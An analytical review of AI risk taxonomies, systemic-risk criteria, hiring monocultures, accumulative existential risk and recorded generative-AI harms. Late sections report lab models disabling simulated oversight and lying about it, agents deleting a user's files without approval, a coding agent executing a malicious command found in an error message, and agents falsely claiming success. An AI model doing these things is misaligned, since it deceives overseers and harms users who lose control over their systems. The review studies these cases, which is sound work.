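Bird and colleagues point out that people may have to write in standard American English to get good results from an image generator, which reinforces the idea that other dialects are inferior. Weidinger and colleagues add that when people adjust their writing instead of complaining, the problem stays hidden from developers. They cite research on Indian users who switch between languages depending on emotion and context. Those users may stick to whichever language a language product handles best, and so lose a way of expressing emotion.

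Someone can put another person's face on the profile of a journalist who doesn't exist. The victim may be mistaken for the author of articles she never wrote, but this has little effect on society as a whole.

Harm to a single language group can affect many people. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, yet Weidinger and colleagues report that nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. Uuk and colleagues could count this as large-scale discrimination, since they give no number for "large-scale". The same problem in a dialect with a few thousand speakers would be much harder to count as large-scale, although each speaker might be just as badly served.

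There is good evidence that Uuk and colleagues dropped these small harms because of their size. One of the 86 documents they reviewed is the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, which has separate types for poor quality of service and for harm between people. They quote a passage from it on political and civic harm, but they did not make either of those two types a category of its own.

However, some of the omitted risks could be large. Fraud is on both older lists, and a wave of AI-assisted scams could cost a country billions. The 86 documents include *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020), yet none of the 13 categories is about crime, so a regulator would have to file mass fraud under the economy or security. Bad medical advice could also harm many people, and it has no category of its own either.

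### Harms that become causes

Some entries on the older lists seem to be missing from the 13 categories but appear among the 50 sources of risk. The 2021 area on human-computer interaction is the clearest case. Apart from stereotyped assistants, its entries have no matching category, but over-reliance and manipulation are both listed as sources.

| Risk on an older list | Source of risk in Uuk and colleagues | What the source leads to, in their description |
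|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on systems that seem human (2021 list) | Automation bias | Poor decisions |
| False or misleading information (2021 list) | Lack of ability to generate accurate information | False or misleading information |
| Exploiting users' trust; targeted manipulation (2021 list) | Ability to persuade; widespread use of persuasion tools | Manipulation of individuals; "systemic harm" |
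| Surveillance and censorship (2021 list) | Surveillance capabilities | More monitoring by governments or companies |
| Misleading images (image-generator list) | Limitations in model generative accuracy | Convincing deepfakes |
| Stereotypes and other bias (both lists) | Incomplete or biased training data | Discriminatory output |
| Worse jobs or job replacement (both lists) | Ability to automate jobs | Displacement, economic disruption, inequality |

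The row on bias needs a qualification. All three teams treat biased training data as a cause, but they differ in which of its effects they list as a risk. Biased data can lead to prejudiced answers, and many prejudiced answers can make a society less equal. Weidinger and colleagues list the prejudiced answers as a risk, as do Bird and colleagues. Uuk and colleagues mention those answers only when describing the source of the risk, and use their discrimination category only for the large-scale result.

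Reclassifying a harm as a source is sometimes an improvement. Over-reliance, for example, doesn't set back anyone's interests by itself. Weidinger and colleagues cite research showing that people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, but this leaves no one worse off until they act on a bad answer. A false statement is also harmless if no one believes it. Both fit the definition of a source better than the definition of a harm.

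Surveillance can reduce people's freedom even if the government never reads their messages or punishes anyone, because people who expect to be watched may stop saying what they think. Weidinger and colleagues discuss this as a "chilling effect". A taxonomy that treats surveillance only as a capability would miss this loss. Uuk and colleagues can still count it under fundamental rights, but only once it is widespread.

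Manipulation can be a cause of harm and, arguably, a harm in itself. Weidinger and colleagues describe software that learned from people's conversations, predicted their replies and planned its own messages to get a particular answer. If a scammer uses such a tool to empty someone's bank account, the loss is the harm and the manipulation is its cause. But if the tool nudges someone towards a purchase she later enjoys, whether she has been harmed depends on how much one values her making up her own mind.

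A list of causes is useful in practice because one cause can contribute to several harms. Doctors who trust software too much may miss a disease, and bank staff who trust it too much may miss a fraud. Training people to check a system's output could help in both cases. Causes also tend to be visible earlier than harms. In their 2023 framework, Weidinger and colleagues treat tests of a model's capabilities as early indicators and suggest measuring energy use as a rough guide to later environmental damage. In this respect they moved towards the approach that Uuk and colleagues took a year later, but they still included small harms.

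The 2024 list, which covers large-scale risks, can overlook individual victims. On the 2021 list, a patient who is told by AI that her aneurysm is probably a hangover has suffered a harm. On the 2024 list, the wrong answer is a source of risk, and what matters is whether such answers damage a society or an economy. If researchers found that false output from AI had almost no effect on elections or public trust, an official using the 2024 list would have a good reason to move on to something else, even though the patient would be no better off.

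Uuk and colleagues list the concentration of power, one of the four "missing" risks, as a risk in its own right. Bird and colleagues discuss something close to it, but as a cause of bias. They observe that a few well-funded companies and universities build most of the leading image generators. This can lead to bias, since a small and similar group of people may not notice that a model draws only Western weddings.

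Uuk and colleagues sometimes put the same problem on both their list of risk categories and their list of risk sources. For example, they include worker exploitation in their economy category and list outsourcing data labelling to low-income countries as a source. Both placements are defensible, since low pay hurts workers now and may widen inequality later. But anyone who adds up entries from the two lists will count some problems twice.

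### How much of the difference comes from scale?

A minimum size can explain why a list of systemic risks leaves out insults. The older lists have no minimum, so size can't explain why they leave out very large risks. Weidinger and colleagues could have included loss of control, just as they included rising inequality. Most of what is missing from the older lists must therefore have another explanation.

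Loss of control is missing from the 2021 list because that list deliberately excluded superintelligence and distant capabilities. Researchers were already studying such risks by then. In 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with catastrophic risks from highly general AI, and their survey is one of the 86 documents behind the 2024 list. Of those documents, 47 date from 2021 or earlier. The three-year gap between the lists matters much more because AI became more capable than because scholars discovered new dangers.

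The lists also differ partly because they cover different technologies. Uuk and colleagues covered AI in general, so a crash caused by high-speed trading belongs on their list, while a list of risks from language models would have little reason to include one. The two older lists differ from each other for the same reason. Only Bird and colleagues have an entry for sexual images, and only the 2021 list has one for malicious code.

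Bird and colleagues exclude indirect harms, so someone who compared only their list with the 2024 one could wrongly conclude that only authors concerned with large-scale harm had noticed environmental risks. The 2021 list also includes environmental risks.

The 2023 list by Weidinger and colleagues is the best test of whether scale explains the gaps, because it is newer and covers different technology but still sets no minimum size of harm. Its area on human autonomy covers systems that compromise human agency or get around "meaningful human control". The example is a trusted chatbot that nudges someone into unsafe behaviour, which is still far from an AI system that escapes its developers. The list also includes the risk of a system giving instructions for making a biological hazard, which is closer to the warfare category. Two of the gaps therefore began to close without any change in scale.

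*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) cites the team's 2022 paper but gives the headings of the 2023 list, including "human autonomy and integrity". A reader relying on that summary would think the team first gave human autonomy its own area in 2022 rather than 2023.

None of the six areas in the 2023 list is about the concentration of power, failures of governance or harm to animals, so a later date and broader technology were evidently not enough to bring these in. The absence of harm to animals is the hardest to explain by date or technology, since the 86 documents include a 2021 paper by Anthis and Paez on extending moral concern to more kinds of beings. The older papers don't explicitly exclude animals, but their authors mostly asked what a model's output does to the people who read it, see it or appear in it, and that question doesn't lead naturally to animals.

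Scale may have had an indirect effect here, since the search terms for the 2024 list led to papers on topics such as arms races and weak regulation. Someone who starts from a chatbot's answer or a generated picture will probably think first of the people who see it and the people it is about.

### Do the lists differ because two fields wrote them?

Another possible explanation is that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety read different work and worry about different things. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. They sorted the risks in these papers into categories adapted partly from the 2021 language-model list and the image-generator list.

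Some of their results fit this explanation. Words such as "injustice" and "disparity" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" almost only in the safety papers. Concerns about lack of legal recourse and unequal environmental damage appeared mostly in the ethics papers, and concerns about self-improving AI and secret cooperation between AI systems mostly in the safety papers.

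Both fields studied the malicious use of AI and the lack of suitable governance. Ethics researchers mainly wanted to know who should be liable and accountable, whereas safety researchers were more concerned with keeping systems technically reliable. Since ethics researchers did study governance, the two older lists probably have no category for it because their authors saw weak governance as a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself.

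The division between ethics and safety also differs from the division by scale. Ethics papers often deal with effects on whole societies, such as changes in working conditions, while safety papers often deal with technical faults that might affect a single robot, such as a model performing badly on unfamiliar data. One of the two authors assigned the risk categories from titles and abstracts alone, and nobody checked the labels independently. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but the boundaries between individual categories may not be.

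Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much papers in each field discuss the other. They had an AI model score the full text of almost every paper, and 95.4% showed little engagement with the other field's positions. They then checked 272 of the papers by hand. Their agreement with the model was fairly low at first and became substantial only after they had read its explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. A simpler measure gave a similar result: 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

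This separation is a poor explanation for why these three lists overlook each other's risks, since Kasirzadeh helped write all of them. It could easily cause such gaps in other lists.

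## When does harm to individuals become a systemic risk?

Critch and Russell count harm to individuals as "societal-scale" when it is "sufficiently widespread", but they give no number. They would probably include a hiring model that wrongly rejects 200,000 applicants. Hacker and colleagues also ask whether the harm damages something that people share, whether anyone can undo it and how it spreads. On their approach, a harm could reach a great many people without being systemic.

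### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and research on complex systems, and took four criteria from them:

- Scale: the harm affects a large part of a system.
- Collective harm: the damage exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, for instance because an institution stops working.
- Irreversibility: the damage lasts a long time, and nobody may be able to undo it.
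- Complexity: the parts of the system affect each other, so one failure can set off others that are hard to predict.

The criteria are fairly loose. In their account, systemic harm exceeds the sum of individual harms only "at times" and is only "potentially" irreversible. They set no minimum for any criterion and don't explain how to classify a risk that meets only two of the four.

They also distinguish four levels at which a systemic risk can arise.

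| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products depend on one model, so they share its flaws | The same bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Financial firms' models all react alike and make a falling market worse |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or reinforces harmful behaviour | A social network recommends whatever keeps people engaged, and public debate suffers |
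| Model and institution | An institution builds a model's flaws into important decisions | Predictive policing directs officers according to biased records |

Harm at any of these levels can be small. A biased model used by one town's police force causes harm at the institutional level, but it doesn't threaten a whole society.

### How many small harms are enough?

Suppose a popular chatbot gives the wrong cooking time for rice and spoils a million dinners. This harm is widespread, so Critch and Russell's wording seems to include it, unless a harm must also be serious. Of the four criteria, it meets only scale. The dinners don't depend on one another and everyone can cook again the next day, so it would be odd to call this a risk to society.

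Suppose that bad medical advice from AI kills 50,000 people over several years, each in a separate incident. Any health ministry would want these deaths on a list of large-scale risks, but a rule that required damage to something shared would exclude them. A large number of separate harms therefore seems to be enough for a systemic risk if each one is severe, but not if each one is trivial.

Harm to enough individuals can also damage something they share. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. One meal contains too little for anyone to notice, but over time the lead can cause mental health problems. If enough people develop them, institutions that depend on mentally healthy people may break down.

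### The same errors, spread out or concentrated

The number of people harmed can be a poor guide to how bad a situation is. Imagine that a million qualified people each apply to the same 10 employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. That makes 2 million wrong rejections. If the employers' errors are independent, the number of people whom all ten reject is

1,000,000 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

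so probably nobody. But if all ten employers use one deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same application, they all reject the same 200,000 people.

| | Ten independent systems | Two independent models, five employers each | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| People with at least one | about 893,000 | 360,000 | 200,000 |
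| People rejected everywhere | about 0.1 | 40,000 | 200,000 |

Measured only by the number of people harmed, ten independent systems are the worst case. But more than 99% of those harmed are still accepted by at least half the employers. With one shared model, every employer rejects the same 200,000 people. When employers decide independently, one can accept an applicant whom another wrongly rejected. This protects all applicants, and a shared model removes that protection.

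Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern "outcome homogenisation": the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it for individuals as

H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if failures were independent

A value of 1 means no more total failure than chance would produce. In the invented example, the shared model gives 0.2 ÷ 0.2¹⁰, or about 2 million. The ratio measures concentration, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean many victims. If only one person in the million were rejected by all ten employers, H would be about 10.

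Bommasani and colleagues argue that being rejected everywhere is a different kind of harm from being rejected once. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that people in a just society relate to each other as equals. Someone who can't get any job, loan or place at college can't take part in society as an equal. On the account of autonomy they use, losing one opportunity isn't a harm if enough good ones remain. That claim is too strong, because an employer who rejects a woman for being a woman has wronged her even if she finds a better job the next day.

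They also tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. In one set of experiments, they trained simple models on German credit records, US census data and records of law students. Models trained on exactly the same examples usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different examples from the same source. The two groups of models had almost identical average error rates, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for racial bias might not reveal it either.

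The results for shared models were mixed. When spotting earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, systems built on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, failed on the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suspect that the systems trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small dataset. How developers adapted a shared model also mattered, and leaving it unchanged generally produced more overlap in failures than retraining all of it. Two employers who build on the same general-purpose model therefore won't necessarily reject the same people.

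### Do real employers reject the same people?

Unlike those experiments, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined hiring. It covered 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play online games and then recommended some of the applicants. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any. On average, the software turned down 41.8% of applications to a position. If each rejection had been independent of the others, only about 0.016% of these people would have been turned down for all ten (0.418¹⁰). This comparison is rough, because people who apply ten times may differ from others, but the paper's own analysis also found that more people were rejected for every position than chance would produce. In an earlier study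 that sent 83,000 applications to large US companies, rejection from every position was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

When the researchers simulated everyone applying to every position, each applicant got at least one recommendation, so no one was shut out of the whole market. But applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

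The same data show how system-wide figures can hide harm. Overall, the software recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, which is above the 80% level below which US regulators become concerned. In about 11% of individual positions, however, that ratio was below 80% by a statistically significant margin.

The pymetrics software was not general-purpose AI, but *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models by having them choose between two invented applicants for a job. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, all ten models rejected the same 5.6% of applicants. Afterwards, all ten rejected the same 17.3%. If each model had chosen at random, all ten would have rejected the same applicant about 0.1% of the time.

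Many of these rejections may have been correct. Post-training also made the models better at judging skills and qualifications, and an applicant can be rejected every time because a rival is stronger. The differences between groups are harder to justify. After post-training, the rate of total rejection ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on race, gender and age, even though Bone and colleagues had changed only names and graduation dates. Bias against older applicants explained most of the gap.

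Employers that buy from different vendors may still get systems that make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern among more accurate models across three datasets. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few employers can afford to build their own systems, so cost also pushes them towards the same ones.

### What if the number of jobs is fixed?

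Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that examples like the invented one rely on an unstated change in the number of jobs. With independent errors, nearly all of the million applicants get an offer, while with the shared model only 800,000 do. If there are only 800,000 jobs, 200,000 people go without in both cases. A shared ranking also need not exclude anyone, because when the top candidate takes one job, the runner-up is first in line for the next.

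In Hedden and Raghavan's smallest example, three candidates compete for two jobs. If every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm may change who is left without a job, but they see no general reason to expect it to exclude whole social groups more often. Whether it does depends on how biased the available algorithms are.

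This objection is good against the claim that shared models cause unemployment, but weaker against the claim that they give jobs to the wrong people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the one each employer used before. Several imperfect judgements can contain more information than one better judgement. Hedden and Raghavan agree that this argument has some merit, although combining many algorithms into one might solve the problem.

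The objection also depends on scarcity. Suppose AI systems that read medical scans miss 20% of tumours, and a patient with a tumour gets a second opinion from another clinic. The chance that both clinics miss it is 4% if their systems make independent errors, but 20% if they use the same model. A shared model can therefore do more damage in medicine than in a job market with a fixed number of places, because no other patient gains when a tumour is missed.

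### Discrimination, false output and environmental damage

Hacker and colleagues apply their criteria to three kinds of harm and conclude that all three can be systemic.

They are most confident about discrimination. One prejudiced answer isn't a systemic risk, but a biased model can repeat its prejudice across millions of interactions. People who lose out on jobs, housing and credit at the same time face disadvantages that reinforce each other, and a software update can't undo years of exclusion. However, much of the evidence they cite is about whether larger models are more biased, a question they need to answer because the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Implicit bias seems to grow with size in some families of models, while other research finds that size doesn't guarantee fairness. None of this research measures how many people lost a job or whether their losses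 reinforced each other. The hiring studies come closer, but they cover one vendor's older software and invented applicants.

The case for treating false output as a systemic risk is weaker. Hacker and colleagues describe ChatGPT falsely connecting a Norwegian man to child murder as a serious individual harm, but not a systemic one if such cases remain exceptional. They think false output becomes systemic when there is so much of it that people stop trusting shared sources of information, including evidence in court. They cite error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, and of 17% and 33% for two companies' legal research tools. The GPT figures are for models from 2022 and 2023, which have since been replaced by much better ones.

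The number of false answers can rise even as the error rate falls, if use grows fast enough. If the rate fell from 40% to 4% while people asked twenty times as many questions, the number of false answers would double. But even a count of false answers wouldn't show that trust had fallen, and Hacker and colleagues cite no measurement of such a fall. They describe how a collective harm could arise but don't establish that it has.

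Environmental damage fits the criteria most naturally. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, everyone shares the climate, and a hotter planet increases the need to cool data centres, which uses more energy. But Hacker and colleagues give no figure for AI's share of the damage, which is again the difficulty. They acknowledge that AI could also help to reduce emissions, but still count its contribution to climate change as a systemic risk. By that standard, many other industries would also create systemic risks, which may well be true but does little to distinguish AI from them.

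### Grok's sexual images on X

The social network X has everything needed for a sexual deepfake like the one in the office case: users' photos, a built-in chatbot called Grok, and an audience of millions. Hacker and colleagues call Grok's large-scale production of nonconsensual sexual images a "nearly perfect example" of a risk that comes from combining a model with a platform. They also cite a January 2026 BBC report that Grok appeared to have made sexual images of children.

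A platform can multiply such harm twice, by making it easy for more people to create pictures and by showing each picture to more viewers. If 10,000 users made one picture each and 1,000 people saw each picture, there would be 10 million views, compared with a dozen in the office case. (These numbers are invented, as Hacker and colleagues give no count of pictures or victims.)

The Grok case probably meets the criterion of scale, and the harm is hard to reverse because people can save and repost the pictures. It is less certain that the harm is collective. Women who have never been targeted might stop posting photos or taking part in public debate, which would be a loss for everyone. That's plausible, but Hacker and colleagues offer no evidence that it happened. Thousands of cases of sexual abuse are a grave matter whether or not public debate suffered.

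The case is also a good reason to assess a model and a platform together. Testing Grok alone could show which pictures it produces, and reviewing X alone could show how posts spread, but neither would show how many people Grok and X harm in combination.

### Can ordinary harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Most discussion of existential risk from AI has concerned a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system taking over. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse it can't recover from. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes a mere accumulation of bad events. The disagreement is partly verbal, because one could call the final collapse the decisive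 event. In practice, though, someone worried about accumulative risk would also monitor fraud, surveillance and unemployment long before any collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and they distrust each other too much to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

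The scenario shows how separate harms could make each other worse, but it isn't a very good test of the theory. Kasirzadeh argues that even a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the shock in this scenario, blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A more convincing example would involve a shock that today's world could easily survive.

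She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but the world also recovered from it, so it is weak evidence for irreversible collapse. Another objection is that such a complicated process is impossible to predict. She accepts that the process is complex and argues that this calls for better monitoring and simulations. She does not specify how much harm would be too much, so nobody could yet use the theory to tell whether a society was close to the threshold.

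### How harms could make each other worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes a related argument that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms interact so that their combined effect is much worse than their sum, and that this combined effect is bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The interaction between separate harms is the most important step in turning harm to individuals into a systemic risk. Suppose a country's security teams can handle 100 serious cyberattacks a month. They could handle 60 attacks on hospitals or 60 on banks, but if both happen in the same month, 20 attacks go unanswered. The whole country shares the teams' capacity, and enough separate harms can use it up.

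Bales describes four ways in which AI could weaken a society's ability to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and make governments less effective.
- Repeated crises could exhaust money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to fix the problems.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

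From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting control over everyone else, competition could lead people to hand most decisions to AI systems that serve them badly, or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have prevented.

Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. Harms can also interact in helpful ways, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other harms. The overall probability depends heavily on how likely each step is. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones had happened, would put the risk of catastrophe at 12.5%, while someone who gave each step a 10% chance would put it at 0.1%. Both could call every step plausible, but they would disagree considerably about how much to spend on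 prevention.

### Could any common harm be called systemic?

If enough small harms can weaken a society, almost any common harm might count as systemic. Even the million spoilt dinners waste food and might reduce trust in AI. Hacker and colleagues themselves warn against a "you-know-it-when-you-see-it" idea of systemic risk, because it would give regulators little guidance.

Hacker and colleagues' own framework partly shares this problem. All three of their test cases qualify as systemic, and the only harms they exclude are isolated ones, such as an incorrect birthday. They don't test a harm that is very common but not systemic. Their criteria could exclude the dinners only if a risk had to meet other criteria besides scale, and they never state such a rule.

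They do respond to the worry that a broad definition would burden too many companies. Lawmakers can recognise a risk as systemic without regulating every model that contributes to it, by limiting legal duties to models above a certain level of computing power or capability, or to companies above a certain size. This is sensible for lawmakers, but it doesn't help a researcher compiling a list of systemic risks decide where to stop.

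A stricter rule would require large scale plus either severe harm to each victim or evidence of damage to something shared. It would count the 50,000 deaths from medical advice as a systemic risk, but not the dinners. False output that misleads people without seriously hurting them would be only a possible systemic risk until someone showed that it was reducing public trust.

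## Do the lists match the harms that have been recorded?

People have used language models on a large scale for four years, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That is long enough to check the ten risks that Weidinger and colleagues labelled "anticipated" in 2021. Criminals clearly use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. Political groups use it for propaganda, but there is much less evidence that the propaganda works. The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed.

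Most of the evidence comes from three sources. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) studied 499 publicly reported incidents. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The middle column of the table is a judgement based on these sources.

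| Anticipated in 2021 | Has it happened? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly inferring private information | Unclear | Little beyond anecdotes, such as a smart-home device that commented on the emotion in its owner's voice |
| Leaking or inferring other sensitive information | Yes, by users' accounts | A tool showed one user access keys from another customer's system |
| Cheaper disinformation | Yes, but its effect is disputed | Many fakes about politics, few signs that they spread widely |
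| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Yes | Companies lost money to fake versions of their own executives |
| Code for cyberattacks or weapons | Yes for cyberattacks | Criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations |
| Surveillance and censorship | Little sign in these sources | Some workers describe AI monitoring by employers |
| Over-reliance on systems that seem human | Yes for over-reliance | People presented AI's false statements in court without checking them |
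| Exploiting users' trust | Disputed | Strong persuasion in experiments, unclear harm outside them |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Partly | Fewer jobs for young workers in some occupations |
| Undermining creative work | Partly | Many copyright disputes, but no good measure of lost income |

Surveillance is not among the 41 harms that Li and colleagues found, but this may be because it goes unreported. People under covert surveillance rarely know about it, and a government that censors its critics has no reason to report doing so.

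### Fraud and cyberattacks

The 2021 list predicted scams by email and chat, in which a model would imitate a relative or keep a conversation going until the victim paid. But most of the financial cases that Li and colleagues link to malicious use involved deepfakes. The list correctly predicted fraud but missed its most visible method because Weidinger and colleagues had excluded models that work with images or sound. This kind of fraud was already happening when the list came out, since the press reports that Li and colleagues cite on fake executives date from 2019 and 2020.

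Weidinger and colleagues also expected models to need less and less human help with writing malicious code. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks more common or more severe overall. Recorded attacks have increased, but some of the increase may come from better detection. Defenders can also use these abilities. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers planted in real software.

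### Disinformation and manipulation

Li and colleagues found 95 incidents of political manipulation or interference, mostly deepfakes about politicians, groups of voters or current events. AI can also write persuasive propaganda. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by humans.

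When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure could be too low, since AI text is hard to recognise. In one study, people took a model for a human 77% of the time after chatting with it for five minutes.

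One likely reason for the small effect is that distributing a message often costs more than writing it. If writing takes up a tenth of a campaign's budget, free text saves at most a tenth. So the 2021 prediction that disinformation would become cheaper was right about the cost of writing, but less clearly right about the cost of a whole campaign.

The evidence on manipulation by chatbots has a similar gap. The 2021 list relied partly on an experiment with two negotiating AI agents, but researchers have since tested tens of thousands of people. In a trivia experiment with money at stake, talking to an AI system changed people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, while talking to another person changed them by 9. In another experiment, conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted at least two months.

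These experiments show that chatbots can persuade people, which isn't always harmful. Few people would object to the conspiracy study, for example. Outside the laboratory, some users have become emotionally dependent on chatbots or developed delusions, and some have killed themselves after long conversations with them. Investigations of these cases were still under way when Bengio and colleagues wrote. It is hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed to the death of someone who may already have been ill.

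Weidinger and colleagues were particularly worried that chatbots would coax private information out of people. One Reddit user who used a chatbot as a therapist told it about intrusive thoughts, apparently without being coaxed, and was terrified of a leak even after deleting the account.

### Jobs

Weidinger and colleagues thought mass unemployment relatively unlikely in the short to medium term, and so far they have been right. Research from the US and Denmark found no link between overall employment and how exposed an occupation is to AI or how much it uses AI.

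Averages can hide losses for some workers, though. Several other studies found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or grew. The 2021 report cited a US government projection that demand for translators would increase rapidly, but AI has since reduced demand for translation on online freelance markets. Those markets are only part of the profession, so the projection could still prove right for translators as a whole.

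The prediction about job quality looks better supported. Weidinger and colleagues expected more people to spend their days checking a model's output. Rowe and colleagues quote posts by workers whose managers order them to use AI without understanding its limits, and who then have to "comb through" what it produces. These posts show that this happens but not how often.

Almost all the employment research predates 2026, and AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the reassuring results are the most likely to go out of date.

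### Risks that were "several years" away

The 2021 list excluded risks that depended on capabilities far beyond the models of the time, such as an AI agent acting on its own against people's wishes. Most of the evidence on such behaviour that Bengio and colleagues reviewed came from laboratories. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI agents still couldn't operate on their own for long enough to escape human control.

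Rowe and colleagues found that Reddit users' posts about privacy and security problems with AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, while companies were releasing models that could plan and carry out tasks on a user's computer. Most posts about runaway agents described consequential actions that the user had not approved and couldn't stop in time. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

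Another user's coding agent hit an error while installing software. The error message contained a malicious command, and the agent ran it to try to fix the problem, which gave a hacker access to the computer. Other agents failed at a task but confidently reported success, and one user discovered the failure only by testing the result. Rowe and colleagues treat such posts as noisy signals rather than established facts.

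These incidents go beyond laboratory results, but they do not amount to a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for AI that nobody controls and that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control. An agent that deletes files before its user can stop it has done real damage, but the user can still switch it off afterwards.

The incidents also don't fit well into either kind of list. The 2021 entry on cyberattacks covers people who use a model to cause harm. In the coding case, a hacker wanted to cause harm, but the agent was working for the victim. Uuk and colleagues include control and security, but only as large-scale risks, and each of these incidents harmed a single user.

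Other excluded risks have not led to recorded harms. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The incidents that Li and colleagues studied include no attack in which a model gave such help. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it has caused no harms to record.

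### Do researchers worry about the wrong risks?

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares the risks that developers and researchers name with those that have led to incidents. In July 2024, its research team collected 461,181 model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times.

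The team compared these mentions with 967 risks from an early version of the repository by Slattery and colleagues, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. They used a language model to sort the mentions and incidents into the repository's seven categories. In a test on risks that people had already sorted, the model's category matched theirs 83% of the time.

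| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and about technical failures and limitations (37% of mentions, compared with 24% of incidents). Both are problems a developer can find by testing a model on its own.

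The paper concludes that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. This is convincing when it comes to developers overlooking malicious use, but weaker for researchers, because the percentages measure different things. A list of 20 risks needs only one entry for fraud, which is 5% of the list, even if half of all incidents are frauds. A better test is whether every incident fits an entry on the list.

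The incidents also involve AI of every kind, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Li and colleagues studied only generative AI incidents, drawn from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Two researchers read every report and recorded up to two harms and two groups of victims for each, along with any contributing failures. Malicious use played a part in 198 of the 499 incidents, or about 40%. The most common harms were impersonation or identity theft (108), political manipulation (95) and loss of rights over creative work or one's own likeness (69).

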